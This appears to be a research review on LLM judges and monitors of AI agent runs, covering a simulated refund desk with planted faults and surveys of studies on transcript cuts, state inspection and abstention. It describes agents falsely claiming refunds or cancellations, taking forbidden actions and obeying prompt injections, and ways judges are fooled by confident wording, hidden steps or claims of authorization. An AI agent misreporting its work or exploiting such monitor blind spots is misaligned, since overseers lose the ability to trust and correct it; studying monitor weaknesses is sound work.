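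The experiment simulates a support desk for an online shop. A customer asks for a refund, and the agent has seven tools, including ones for looking up the order, checking eligibility and paying the refund. Under a written procedure, the agent must verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy for the item and confirm eligibility. It must then refund exactly the authorized amount or escalate the case, and reply without claiming anything the tools didn't show. Some customers are due a full refund and some a refund minus a restocking fee. The agent must escalate the other four kinds of case: a late request, a non-refundable item, someone else's order and an order already refunded.

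The refund tool pays out even if the agent never checked eligibility. Mohammadi intended this because a real payment interface would do the same, and because the judge would have nothing to find if the shop blocked such refunds.

A fixed six-step script plays the agent and always follows the procedure. To produce a faulty run, a program makes one edit to the script and replays it against a fresh copy of the shop, so every tool output comes from the simulation. Each faulty run therefore has a clean parent, the correct run it was made from. The test set has 100 clean runs and 300 faulty ones, 50 for each type of fault.

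| Fault | What the agent does wrong | Final reply | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | unchanged | correct |
| Invented argument | Asks for the policy on a made-up product code | unchanged | correct |
| Skipped check | Refunds the order total without checking eligibility | unchanged | correct for full refunds, wrong if a fee applies |
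| Ignored observation | Checks, then refunds the full total despite a fee | unchanged | wrong |
| Early stop | Stops before refunding or escalating | replaced by a holding message | wrong |
| Invented promise | Adds a false sentence, e.g. that a courier will collect the item | one sentence longer | correct |

The outcome is correct if the run ends in the right refund or an escalation, whatever the reply says. By that standard, 125 of the 300 faults make the outcome incorrect, and the other 175 do not. In 200 of the 300 cases, the fault leaves the reply unchanged, word for word.

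Mohammadi used the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 as two judges and gave both the procedure and the list of possible faults. The reply-only judge also received the request and the final reply, and was told to flag a run only if the reply itself gave a reason to. The step-checking judge also received every thought, tool call and tool output, and was told to check each step against the procedure.

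### Recall without detection

The reply-only judge flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults in each of the four types that leave the reply unchanged. It can't have detected any of them, because its input was the same as for the clean run. The figures could easily be mistaken for those of a mediocre judge that catches about half of the hidden faults.

To see this formally, let $V(\tau)$ be the judge's view of run $\tau$, and let $p(v)$ be the probability that the judge flags a run when its view is $v$. For $n$ faulty runs $\tau_i$ with clean parents $\tau_i^0$, the expected paired discrimination is

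$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\,p(V(\tau_i)) - p(V(\tau_i^0))\,\right]$$

If a fault leaves the view unchanged, then $V(\tau_i) = V(\tau_i^0)$ and the two terms cancel, so the sum is zero if every fault does this. Expected recall averages only the first term, so it can still be anything from 0 to 1. On such faults, it equals the judge's flag rate on the clean parents.

The argument doesn't depend on the model or its instructions, and it applies to any cut, provided the judge has no other source of information, such as a tool for querying the shop's database. It gives an expected value because a model may answer the same question differently on two occasions. In the main runs, which Mohammadi carried out in August 2026 with random sampling switched off, the reply-only judge produced the same verdict, confidence and written explanation for both members of all 151 such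 pairs. (The other 49 hidden faults had parents that were not among the 100 clean runs.)

If a share $h$ of the faults is hidden in this way, the judge's overall paired discrimination cannot exceed $1 - h$ in expectation. Two thirds of the faults here are hidden from a reply-only judge, so even a perfect one could score at most 0.33.

| Fault | Reply-only: recall | Reply-only: paired discrimination | Step-checking: recall | Step-checking: paired discrimination |
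|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | 34% | 0.00 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Invented argument | 34% | 0.00 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Skipped check | 74% | 0.00 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Ignored observation | 76% | 0.00 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Early stop | 100% | +0.66 | 96% | +0.96 |
| Invented promise | 50% | +0.16 | 18% | +0.18 |
| Clean runs flagged | 33% | | 0% | |

The judge caught hidden faults because it tended to flag certain kinds of reply, even when the run was clean. Among the clean runs, it flagged 13 of 17 full refunds, 10 of 17 refunds with a fee and 10 of 16 cases where the order had already been refunded, but none of the 50 other escalations. An agent can ignore a restocking fee only where there is one, so all 50 of those faults occurred in cases that the judge tended to flag anyway. The wrong-tool fault can occur in any case, including the kinds that the judge never flagged, so the judge's recall on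 it was lower.

Subtracting the overall false-alarm rate from recall doesn't fix the problem. The judge flagged 109 of the 200 hidden faults (54.5%) and 33% of the clean runs, so it still appears to detect faults it could not see, by a margin of 21.5 percentage points. The difference disappears only when each faulty run is compared with its own parent.

It also doesn't help enough to separate the faults that spoil the outcome from those that don't. The judge's recall was 84% on the first group and 45% on the second, which suggests that it catches most of the faults that matter. But the paired figures are +0.39 and +0.05, and all of the +0.39 comes from early stops, where the customer gets a holding message instead of an answer.

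In October, Mohammadi reran the reply-only prompt with the same model on a newer version of its serving software. The judge's recall on the four hidden types fell to between 20% and 26%, and the number of clean runs it flagged fell from 33 to 23. An evaluator tracking only recall would have reported a sharp decline, although the judge had detected none of these faults either time.

The step-checking judge flagged all 200 hidden faults and none of the 100 clean runs. But 100 clean runs are too few to show that it would be safe in production. The 95% confidence interval for its false-alarm rate reaches 3.6%. If 5% of runs had faults, a false-alarm rate that high would make nearly half of its warnings false. At the same fault rate, about nine in ten of the reply-only judge's warnings would be false, based on its measured rates.

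### Separating what the judge sees from what it is told

The two judges differed in their instructions as well as in what they were shown. To separate the effects of these differences, Mohammadi ran an experiment in October that tested each set of instructions with each view, using the same model and output format throughout. He published the planned comparisons before starting. He also added parents for the faults that lacked them, so all 300 faults had one.

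| View | Instruction | Clean runs flagged | Paired discrimination, reply unchanged | Paired discrimination, reply changed | All faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request and reply | Judge the reply | 22.7% | 0.00 | +0.46 | +0.15 |
| Request and reply | Check each step | 15.6% | −0.01 | +0.49 | +0.16 |
| All steps | Judge the reply | 0% | +0.69 | +0.60 | +0.66 |
| All steps | Check each step | 0% | +1.00 | +0.53 | +0.84 |

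(The −0.01 is a single pair out of 200 in which the model answered the same input differently.)

The better instruction made almost no difference when the judges couldn't see the steps. When they could, it raised discrimination on the hidden faults from +0.69 to +1.00. Across all faults, the top and bottom rows differ by 0.69, and adding the steps while keeping the instruction at "judge the reply" accounts for 0.51 of that. An evaluator who compared only those two rows would have attributed the whole difference to cutting the steps.

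The judge that saw all the steps but had to judge the reply still flagged all 100 skipped checks and ignored observations. Mismatched amounts can't explain all of these detections. The planted faults leave the script's original reply in place, so it gives the authorized sum even when the agent has paid more, but the judge also flagged the 25 skipped checks on full refunds, where the two amounts agree. It missed mostly minor faults, flagging 32 of 50 invented arguments and 6 of 50 wrong tools. A redundant lookup makes no difference to the customer, so a judge asked about the quality of the reply has some reason to let it pass.

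### Promises that the full log did not expose

Every invented promise appears in the final reply, and nothing in the full log supports it. Yet the step-checking judge's paired discrimination on these faults was +0.18, barely higher than the +0.16 for the judge that saw only the reply.

Even that small success came mostly from one of the four promises that the program planted as faults. The step-checking judge flagged the promise of a 10-euro voucher all 8 times, but it flagged the other three only once in 42 runs. In one run the reply ended "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", although no tool output mentioned a subscription. The judge found all six steps correct and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92. A keyword count suggests that the judge had usually read the reply. In its explanations, it mentioned the reply in 39 of the 41 misses and named the invented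 content in 11 of them.

Taking three samples from the judge and following the majority didn't help either. It raised the time per run from about 10 seconds to about 30. The majority missed 42 invented promises, and for 32 of them, none of the three samples had flagged the run.

Real agents also make false claims that judges accept despite having the full record. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, collected 9,876 customer-service runs by eight families of models on the τ²-bench benchmark. Of the 1,730 failures, 616 were false successes, which ended with the agent claiming to have done something it hadn't, such as issuing a refund. Advani then gave five judge models about 200 runs, about half false successes and half real ones, in three views. The scores below are areas under the ROC curve, the probability that a judge rates a random false success as more suspicious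 than a random real one, so 0.5 is chance.

| Judge model | Whole run | Without the closing message | User requests and tool outputs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.521 | 0.545 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.605 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.530 | 0.534 | 0.479 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.551 | 0.545 |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 | 0.550 |

Deleting the agent's closing message improved the score for four of the five models. The gains are small for a sample of this size, but there is no sign that the cut did harm. Advani attributes the poor results to the agents' confident wording, which the judges took as evidence that the work was done. Supplying the benchmark's full task specification didn't solve the problem, since the best score with it was 0.632.

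In *trajectory-judge*, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 judge failed in a different way. Given the full log, it flagged 397 of the 400 runs as faulty, including every clean one, so its recall was 99% but its paired discrimination was about zero. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was still 0.85, but flagging every run would have scored about the same because three quarters of them were faulty. The judge named the correct step in 222 of the 297 faults it flagged, so it could often locate a fault even though its verdicts didn't reflect whether there was one. Only one prompt was tried, so it is unclear whether the model or the prompt caused the failure.

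### Planted faults and an agent's own faults

The gap between +0.15 and +0.84 depends heavily on the mix of faults, which Mohammadi chose. To see what a real agent would do, he had the same Qwen model handle 60 refund cases and labeled the runs with a rule-based program, which found faults in 13 of them. In all 13 the agent stopped too early, most often when the order had already been refunded.

On these runs, the reply-only judge flagged 11 of the 13 faulty runs and 18 of the 47 others. The step-checking judge, which saw the full log, flagged 6 of the 13 and 4 of the 47. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from recall gives 0.46 for the reply-only judge and 0.38 for the step-checking judge. Thirteen faults are too few to establish which judge is better, but the full log no longer has a large advantage. In the seven early stops that the step-checking judge missed, the agent looked up the order,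 did nothing more and wrote a reply that read like a resolution. The planted set had no faults of this kind. The labels are also incomplete, since the program can't detect wrong tools or invented promises.

None of the agent's 60 replies matched the script's wording either. An agent that refunds the wrong amount will probably state that amount in its reply, as this one did in all 20 of its refund replies. The fault would then change what the judge sees, and the result would no longer have to be exactly zero. In practice the judge might do little better, because the request and reply don't include the order total or the fee it would need to check the amount.

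The runs are also very short. The step-checking judge's prompts averaged about 1,000 tokens, including the instructions, and the reply-only judge's about 580. The experiment therefore shows what a judge can do when the relevant step is easy to find in a short log. Both judge models are small and date from 2024, and all the runs took place in one simulated shop. The zero for hidden faults holds for any model, but the other figures may not.

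### Judging from the state instead of the transcript

An evaluator without a transcript may still be able to inspect what the agent left behind, such as a database, a folder or a browser profile. On the refund desk, a program that compared the final refund or escalation with the correct one would catch all 125 faults that make the outcome wrong, including 75 that are not visible in the reply. It would miss the other 175. The derivation above also applies when the view is the final state, because a full refund paid without the eligibility check leaves the same balance as one paid after it.

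Such faults are common among real agents. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, examined runs on τ-bench, an earlier version of the same customer-service benchmark, which scores an agent largely by comparing databases. They had GPT-5 read the whole transcript along with the policy and the task's expected solution. GPT-5 flagged violations in 27% to 78% of the runs that the benchmark had counted as successes, depending on the agent and the domain. Some agents had taken forbidden actions, and others had misstated the policy or invented details. Cao and colleagues checked all 131 flagged successes in the airline domain by hand and confirmed about 95% of them.

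State can reveal harm that a transcript judge overlooks, though. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) compared three judges that used the same model and the same definition of harm. One read only the transcript, one could inspect only the state, and one had both. The table shows how many harmful runs each judge caught, with another column for runs flagged by either of the single-source judges.

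| Test set | Harmful runs | Transcript only | State only | Either of the two | One judge with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with shell access to files | 44 | 30 | 39 | 41 | 40 |
| Browser agent | 22 | 5 | 21 | 21 | 20 |
| OS-Harm, desktop agent | 61 | 41 | 39 | 47 | 42 |

On the file and browser tasks, the state judge did better than the transcript judge, even though it did not see the transcript. But these two sets favor the state judge, because a harmful run counted only if a separate program could confirm the damage in the state. OS-Harm has the opposite bias, because people labeled its runs from the transcript, and the transcript judge did slightly better there.

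"State" also means something different on OS-Harm. The state judge had no live computer to inspect, so it used recordings of the screen at every step and the files that existed before the agent started. It lacked only the agent's reasoning and code. The transcript judge had the agent's reasoning and a caption of the final screen. The comparison is therefore between a judge that saw most of the tool outputs but not the actions and one that saw a transcript with nearly all of the tool outputs removed. The two judges caught almost the same number of harms, but often in different runs.

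The state judge missed harms that left no lasting mark. Of the ten harmful runs that only the transcript judge caught, eight were OS-Harm runs in which the agent complied with an instruction it should have refused but changed nothing on the computer. Timing also mattered. In one run, a keylogger had not yet had any effect when the state judge checked the computer. In another, the agent had deleted documents, and the judge couldn't tell a deleted file from one that had never existed.

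On the file and browser tasks, the transcript judge often saw the harmful action and excused it, so its misses had less to do with missing evidence. Setia and colleagues counted phrases in the judge's explanations. For its 31 misses, 16 explanations cited the agent's instructions and 11 described the operation as routine, whereas at most one of the explanations for its 35 correct detections did either. In a small follow-up experiment, an agent copied a user's access log into a folder named "stolen_user_data". The transcript judge flagged this in all three runs when the task asked for a short compliance confirmation, but in none of three when the task also declared that everything was authorized. The state judge caught it in every run. Three runs per condition is very few, but like Advani's results, these suggest that removing the parts of a record that make the agent's actions seem acceptable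 can sometimes help a judge.

The state judge's extra detections came with more false alarms. Only OS-Harm has harmless runs labeled by people, and on 86 of those the transcript judge raised 6 false alarms, the state judge 14, and the two together 15. Combining the judges caught six more harmful runs than the transcript judge alone but wrongly flagged nine more harmless ones. Recall minus the false-alarm rate is 0.60 for both the transcript judge alone and the combination. On the browser tasks, the state judge raised no false alarms, but it reached no verdict on 26 of the 53 harmless runs.

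Setia and colleagues advise against giving one judge both the transcript and the state. On OS-Harm, their combined judge made an average of 12.6 tool calls per run, about half the state judge's 24.1, apparently because it had already read what happened in the transcript. They also conclude that it missed more harms than the state judge, but their counts don't support this. Across the three test sets, the combined judge missed 24 harms and gave no verdict on one, while the state judge missed 28. With GPT-4.1 as the judge model, on about half of OS-Harm, the combined judge caught 24 of 31 harms and the state judge caught 18 of 30. There is therefore little evidence that investigating less made the combined judge worse than a judge with only the state. Using two separate judges did catch more harms overall, but it also raised more false alarms and cost more money.

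A larger comparison supports giving the judge access to the environment's state as well as the transcript. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 516 agent runs covering web research, files, databases and office software. Letting the judge inspect the environment with tools, in addition to reading the transcript, raised its F1 score for task completion from 59.0 to 72.4 with GPT-5-mini and from 64.5 to 77.3 with DeepSeek-V3.2. The gains were largest for slide presentations (31 and 25 points) and smallest for databases (2 and 6 points). This may be because the office transcripts list raw mouse and keyboard actions, which show little of the resulting document, while a database agent's queries and their results already show much of the state.

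## The same runs judged with part of the record hidden

The judges at the refund desk saw either every step or none. In *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026) tested what happens when judges see only some of the steps. Using four existing benchmarks, they prepared seven versions of each of 1,762 recorded runs and 441 pairs of runs: the original, three with some steps hidden, and three with those steps put back. The run, its label and the question put to the judge stayed the same, so a verdict could change only because the judge saw a different version or by chance.

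Sheshanarayana and Goli use the term "verification transport" for cases where a correct verdict stays correct after the change of view. Their main measure is the transport failure rate, the share of correct verdicts that become incorrect after the change. Unlike paired discrimination, it can be calculated without a clean parent for each faulty run.

### Four benchmarks, seven judges

| Benchmark | Cases | What the judge decides | Balanced accuracy from guessing | Gemini 3.7 Flash on the original view |
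|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentProcessBench | 250 | Whether one given step was helpful, neutral or harmful | 33% | 64.8% |
| ATBench | 758 | Whether the run was safe | 50% | 56.9% |
| Plan-RewardBench | 441 pairs | Which of two runs was better | 50% | 71.7% |
| AgentDojo | 754 | Whether the agent did what the user asked and nothing unauthorized | 50% | 76.5% |

In the last column, the judge gives its verdict directly, and a missing verdict counts as an error. The other six judge models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, two sizes of GPT-OSS, two of Gemma 4, and Llama 4 Maverick.

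In *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two human experts labeled every step, and a step that builds on an earlier error counts as harmful until the agent corrects the error. A judge may therefore need the earlier steps to see what is wrong with a step that looks reasonable by itself. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses runs generated with simulated tools, and some contain risks planted early that take effect only several turns later. Plan-RewardBench, from *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), pairs a good run with a plausible but worse one. In AgentDojo, some of the text the agent reads contains planted instructions (prompt injection), and the judge should fail any run in which the agent obeyed them.

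Most of these records are short. ATBench runs average about 4,000 tokens, and the averages in Plan-RewardBench range from about 1,200 to 6,600, depending on the type of task. All seven models can easily take in that much text, so shortening a record is unlikely to help by removing excess, and the study mostly measures the harm that cutting does.

### Three ways to hide steps

For each reduction, a program picks a stretch of the record, replaces it with a marker containing an identifier, and stores the original so that it can restore the record exactly. The program doesn't use the label or any judge's verdict, and no agent runs again.

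The *history* reduction replaces earlier steps with a marker and keeps the recent ones, always including the last tool call and its output. This is close to tail-only truncation, except that the marker shows the judge that something is missing, and the user's request presumably stays, since the judge has to decide whether the agent fulfilled it. It removes more information than ordinary compaction, which replaces the old steps with a summary.

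*Grouped operations* imitates a system in which one high-level action, such as "process the order", carries out many small ones. The program takes the longest unbroken block with at least two tool calls and their outputs and presents it as a single action.

*Delegation* imitates an agent that hands part of its task to another agent, though no second agent existed. The program hides a block with at least one tool call and its output behind a marker for delegated work. Sheshanarayana and Goli say the judge sees the result that came back, but in their published algorithm the marker replaces the whole block. The judge would then see much the same thing as with grouped operations, which may be why the two reductions gave almost identical results.

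The three reductions hide different amounts of the record. In a short run, the longest unbroken block may contain nearly every tool call, including the last, whereas the history reduction always leaves the end of the run visible. So a lower failure rate for the history reduction doesn't show that early steps matter less than others.

### Four procedures and their failure rates

Each model judged every view using four procedures. In *direct* judging, it reads the view and gives a verdict. In *evidence-first* judging, it must decide whether the visible evidence is sufficient and abstain if it isn't. In *on-request* judging, it may ask to see one hidden stretch and then has to decide. In *audited* judging, it reviews its evidence-first verdict without new evidence and may change it or abstain.

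The table gives the transport failure rates. The brackets split each into wrong verdicts and missing ones, with small differences from rounding.

| Procedure | Grouped operations | Delegation | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 16.4% (15.8 + 0.7) | 17.3% (16.5 + 0.8) | 14.1% (13.2 + 0.9) |
| Evidence-first | 34.5% (10.6 + 24.0) | 34.0% (10.4 + 23.6) | 18.7% (10.9 + 7.8) |
| On-request | 25.0% (17.5 + 7.5) | 23.6% (16.5 + 7.0) | 18.2% (13.2 + 5.0) |
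| Audited | 49.3% (9.4 + 39.9) | 50.2% (9.2 + 41.0) | 30.7% (11.6 + 19.1) |
| All four pooled | 31.0% (13.4 + 17.7) | 30.9% (13.2 + 17.7) | 20.3% (12.2 + 8.0) |

Sheshanarayana and Goli report the pooled figure of about 31% in their abstract, but more than half of it consists of missing verdicts, nearly all from procedures that tell the judge to abstain when in doubt. The first row is more relevant to an evaluator who asks a model for a plain verdict on a cut transcript.

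The failure rate also varied by model. With all benchmarks and reductions pooled, direct judging failed on 10.1% of the originally correct verdicts with Gemini 3.7 Flash and on 22.0% with Llama 4 Maverick.

### Abstaining when steps are missing

The evidence-first judge abstains more because its prompt forbids guessing at hidden details and requires it to abstain when the evidence is insufficient. The direct prompt never mentions abstaining, and direct judges returned a verdict on 98.7% of the reduced views, about as often as on the originals. Both prompts tell the judge not to treat a hidden part of the record as good or bad merely because it is hidden. But a direct judge still has to choose a verdict, so in practice it must assume something about what it can't see.

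Gemini 3.7 Flash's results depended heavily on its instructions. On AgentDojo with grouped operations, judging directly led it to fail on 6.4% of the cases it had originally judged correctly, while judging evidence-first led it to fail on 95.2%. Almost all of the evidence-first failures must be abstentions, since 99.4% of them became correct verdicts again once the hidden steps were restored. When the model could request the hidden steps, its failure rate was 3.4%. It had detected that evidence was missing, and it used that evidence well when it could get it.

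Other models gained less from being able to request the hidden steps, and GPT-OSS 120B did worse. On the same runs, it failed on 15.1% when judging directly and on 55.7% when it could make requests. Its prompt did not allow it to abstain, but about half of its failures in the request setting across the study were missing verdicts, presumably because of invalid replies or requests that were not followed by a verdict. Across all models and benchmarks, judges that could request the hidden steps did so in only 37.4% of cases, and their share of wrong verdicts was no lower than that of judges that couldn't.

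A judge is right to abstain if the only proof that an agent obeyed a planted instruction is in the text hidden behind the marker. The effect of an abstention depends on how the evaluator handles it. Sending the run to a person takes some time, whereas LangWatch would count it as a failed run.

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, follow earlier work in using coverage (the share of cases decided) and the error rate on those cases to describe a judge that may abstain. If the judge abstains on the cases it is most likely to get wrong, its error rate should fall as its coverage falls.

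Judges that abstained more were barely more accurate when they did give a verdict. With grouped operations, direct judges gave a verdict on 99.3% of the cases they had originally judged correctly, and 15.9% of those verdicts were wrong. Evidence-first judges decided 76.0% and were wrong on 13.9% of them. Audited judges decided 60.1% and were wrong on 15.6%. Most of the abstentions were on cases that the judges would otherwise have got right. These error rates are calculated from the table above, and the comparison is rough because each procedure starts from a different set of originally correct verdicts.

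Pavlíček and colleagues found something similar in fact-checking, where each judge read a fixed set of evidence on 300 claims. A 9-billion-parameter judge was right on 186 claims, and a 27-billion-parameter judge from the same model family was right on 156. The larger judges in the study declined to give a verdict far more often and were no more accurate when they gave one. With the relevant evidence removed, the judges still gave verdicts on 7% to 14% of claims. Some of those verdicts may have been right, because a model's training data can cover a well-known claim. A judge of agent transcripts can't rely on training data in this way, because the data doesn't cover what a particular agent did.

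Auditing made the verdicts on the reduced views worse. The second pass fixed 8.7% of the verdicts that were wrong or missing but spoiled 28.5% of those that were right. The auditor is told to check whether necessary evidence is hidden, and it can nearly always find a reason to doubt when a marker is visible.

### Faulty runs that become passes

For ATBench and AgentDojo, Sheshanarayana and Goli also report which way the wrong verdicts went.

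| Procedure | Faulty runs first rejected, then passed | Good runs first passed, then rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 41.3% | 6.6% |
| Evidence-first | 29.4% | 4.7% |
| On-request | 26.2% | 13.1% |
| Audited | 24.8% | 5.4% |

With part of the record hidden, direct judges passed about two in five of the faulty runs they had caught on the full record. This is far above the overall failure rate because about four in five of the originally correct verdicts on these benchmarks were passes (estimated from the published rates). An evaluator who wants to catch unsafe runs would badly underestimate the damage by relying on the 14% to 17% in the first row of the earlier table.

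Hiding earlier screenshots had the opposite effect with web and phone agents, mostly making judges reject good runs. This is probably because a judge of a shopping task looks for proof that the item is in the basket and rejects the run without it, whereas a safety judge looks for a harmful action and may pass the run if that action is hidden. *ClinDet-Bench* (2026) describes a related error in medical questions with missing information, where models mostly went wrong by treating unmentioned findings as absent.

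Abstaining reduces these false passes but leaves many good runs without a verdict. On-request judging also reduced false passes, but it doubled the share of good runs that judges rejected.

### Hiding more, and putting it back

Two further tests used only Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS 120B, on AgentProcessBench and ATBench. In one, Sheshanarayana and Goli hid about 25%, 50% and 75% of the evidence in the selected stretch, with each larger cut containing the smaller ones. In the other, they retried the failed verdicts in three ways: with the same reduced view, with only the names of the actions and tools restored in order, and with everything restored.

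| Judge and benchmark | Failure rate, 25% hidden | Failure rate, 75% hidden | Recovered by asking again | Recovered with names only | Recovered with everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, AgentProcessBench | 24.3% | 31.4% | 22.5% | 42.8% | 80.0% |
| GPT-OSS, AgentProcessBench | 21.5% | 29.6% | 24.6% | 34.0% | 82.5% |
| Gemini, ATBench | 17.7% | 21.1% | 33.1% | 53.9% | 81.9% |
| GPT-OSS, ATBench | 16.9% | 22.9% | 30.2% | 47.2% | 73.6% |

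Hiding 75% of the evidence instead of 25% raised the failure rate by only 3 to 8 points, and the rate at 50% did not always fall between the other two. A straight line through the published rates for 25% and 75% would put the failure rate at 14% to 21% with nothing hidden. The true relationship may well not be linear, since the first 25% hidden could contain the most useful evidence. But the rates also suggest that many verdicts would have changed without any cut.

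The recovery test supports the same conclusion. When the judges saw the same reduced view again, between 22.5% and 33.1% of the failed verdicts became correct. The researchers had set the temperature, which controls random variation in a model's output, to zero, but this doesn't make a hosted model fully repeatable.

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) measured the effect by having judges compare the same pairs of chat answers ten times at temperature zero. On one benchmark, two runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro disagreed on an average of 4.9% of comparisons. Among the comparisons where its verdict changed at least once, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. Across judges, the effect ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to between 5% and 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a higher average of 13.6% for repeated comparisons.

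A failed verdict in the transport study has already changed once, so cases where the judge's verdict varies between attempts are bound to be common among the failures, and asking again will turn some of them back. But asking again isn't a remedy, because two attempts at the same view are interchangeable, so on average as many correct verdicts should turn wrong on the second attempt as wrong ones turn right. If 28% of verdicts failed and asking again recovered a quarter of them, seven in a hundred verdicts would turn right, but about seven others would turn wrong. Sheshanarayana and Goli asked again only about the failures, so their test could show only the gains.

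Restoring only the tool names recovered 9 to 21 points more than asking the judge again did. With asking again as the baseline, the names gave 16% to 43% of the improvement that full restoration gave. A list of names can show that a required check never took place, but most of the remaining recovery depended on information the list leaves out, namely the tools' inputs and outputs and the agent's own text.

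### How many failures come from the cut

The study never showed the judges the original view twice, so it didn't measure how many verdicts change by chance. The restored views are a rough substitute because they contain everything in the original, arranged slightly differently. Across all procedures, restoring the hidden steps recovered 85.5% of the failed verdicts and spoiled 5.2% of the surviving ones.

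Let $F$ be the transport failure rate on a reduced view, $R$ the share of failures that restoration recovers, and $D$ the share of surviving verdicts that it spoils. Then the share of originally correct verdicts that are wrong or missing on the restored view is

$$F_{\text{restored}} = F\,(1 - R) + (1 - F)\,D$$

Applied to the pooled rates, this gives:

| Reduction | Failure rate, steps hidden | Recovered | Spoiled | Failure rate, steps restored |
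|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped operations | 31.0% | 87.9% | 5.3% | 7.4% |
| Delegation | 30.9% | 86.9% | 5.4% | 7.8% |
| History | 20.3% | 79.8% | 4.9% | 8.0% |

Between 7% and 8% of the originally correct verdicts fail even when no evidence is missing. That is about a quarter of the published failure rate for grouped operations and delegation, and about two fifths of the rate for the history reduction, which leaves about 12 percentage points that the missing steps can explain in the history reduction.

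With direct judging, the share is larger still. A simple average over the 28 combinations of model and benchmark gives a failure rate of 15.8% with the history hidden and 8.7% with it restored. So more than half of the published failure rate may be due to chance and the changed layout rather than to cutting the history.

Judges differed widely around this average. On Plan-RewardBench, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed on 42.7% of its originally correct verdicts with the history hidden and about 29% with it restored. On AgentDojo, Gemini 3.7 Flash failed on 5.4% with the history hidden and about 0.4% with it restored, so hiding the history caused nearly all of its failures there.

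### Failure rate and lost accuracy

The transport failure rate is a different measure from the drop in accuracy because it leaves out cases where a cut turns a wrong verdict into a right one.

Let $a$ be the judge's accuracy on the original view and $g$ the share of originally wrong or missing verdicts that become correct on the reduced view. The net loss of accuracy is

$$L = aF - (1 - a)\,g$$

Suppose a judge gets 700 of 1,000 runs right on the full record. After the cut, it gets 16.4% of those 700 wrong, which is about 115 runs. If it also corrects 10% of its 300 original errors by chance, it gains 30 correct verdicts. It is then right on 615 runs, so its accuracy falls from 70% to 61.5%, a loss of about 8.5 points. Without those gains, the loss would be 11.5 points, not 16.4.

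The 10% is invented, and in practice the figure could be higher. When there are only two possible verdicts, changing a wrong one always makes it right. If the cut changes wrong verdicts as often as right ones, then $g = F$ and the formula becomes

$$L = F\,(2a - 1)$$

A failure rate of 16.4% then means a net loss of 6.6 points at 70% accuracy, but only 2.3 points at 57%, which is roughly Gemini 3.7 Flash's accuracy on ATBench.

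Sheshanarayana and Goli define a balanced accuracy measure that could be applied to any view but report it only for the original. For the reduced views, their appendices give the share of cases with a usable verdict, how the failures divide into wrong and missing verdicts, and the direction of the errors on two benchmarks. None of these figures includes the verdicts that a cut corrected, so readers can't calculate the net loss from the published data.

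This matters because many of the judges were not much better than guessing on the original view. On ATBench, most direct judges had a balanced accuracy between 55% and 62%. Li and colleagues had obtained 76.4% with the older Gemini 3 Flash and 73.7% with GPT-5.4, using their own prompt and the full set of 1,000 runs, about half of them unsafe. On AgentProcessBench, Gemma 4 31B scored 24.4% with the direct prompt, below the 33% expected from guessing, but 64.4% with the evidence-first prompt. The low score looks more like a problem with the prompt or the output format than an inability to judge.

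The failure rate is not very informative for a judge this weak. A judge that ignores the transcript and tosses a coin will, on average, get half of its originally correct verdicts wrong on any second view, yet its accuracy stays at 50%. A judge that calls every run safe never changes its verdict, so its failure rate is zero, but its balanced accuracy is also 50%. Both judges are useless, but the failure rate makes the first look fragile and the second perfectly robust.

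Both tendencies seem to be present in the study. On Plan-RewardBench, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a balanced accuracy of 52.7% and failure rates between 39% and 47%, close to random guessing. On ATBench, Gemma 4 31B had a balanced accuracy of 56.4%, but its failure rates were only 3.5% to 9.7%, as one would expect from a judge that calls nearly every run safe.

Gemini 3.7 Flash on AgentDojo is more informative, since it scored 76.5% on the original view and its verdicts were stable when nothing was missing. When it judged directly, each of the three reductions caused it to lose between 5% and 6% of its correct verdicts, and restoring the hidden steps recovered at least 93% of the lost verdicts. Even for this judge, the net loss of accuracy could be smaller, because hiding steps may also have corrected some of its errors.

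## Judging steps from the start of a run or from the last few steps

A judge that scores each step of a run separately may be missing the earlier steps, the later steps, or both. A monitor that watches an agent at work cannot see the later steps. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentForesight*, call this setting online auditing. At each step, the auditor reads the run so far and either lets it continue or raises an alarm. They argue that a diagnosis made after the run comes too late to prevent wasted tool calls or irreversible side effects. An evaluator who scores steps after the run has ended can also show the judge the later steps.

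### What later steps add

*Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures how a judge's scores change as it is shown more of the run. The runs come from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. The main judge was JEV, a commercial model that answers a yes-or-no question with a number between 0 and 1 and writes no text. JEV judged whether each action contributed usefully to the goal, without seeing the agent's reasoning.

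If $o_i$ is what the agent saw just before action $a_i$, the shortest view for judging action $a_t$ is

$$(o_0, a_0), (o_1, a_1), \dots, (o_t, a_t)$$

This includes the action but not its result. The next view adds the result, which Liu and colleagues call immediate feedback, and longer views add 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the remaining run.

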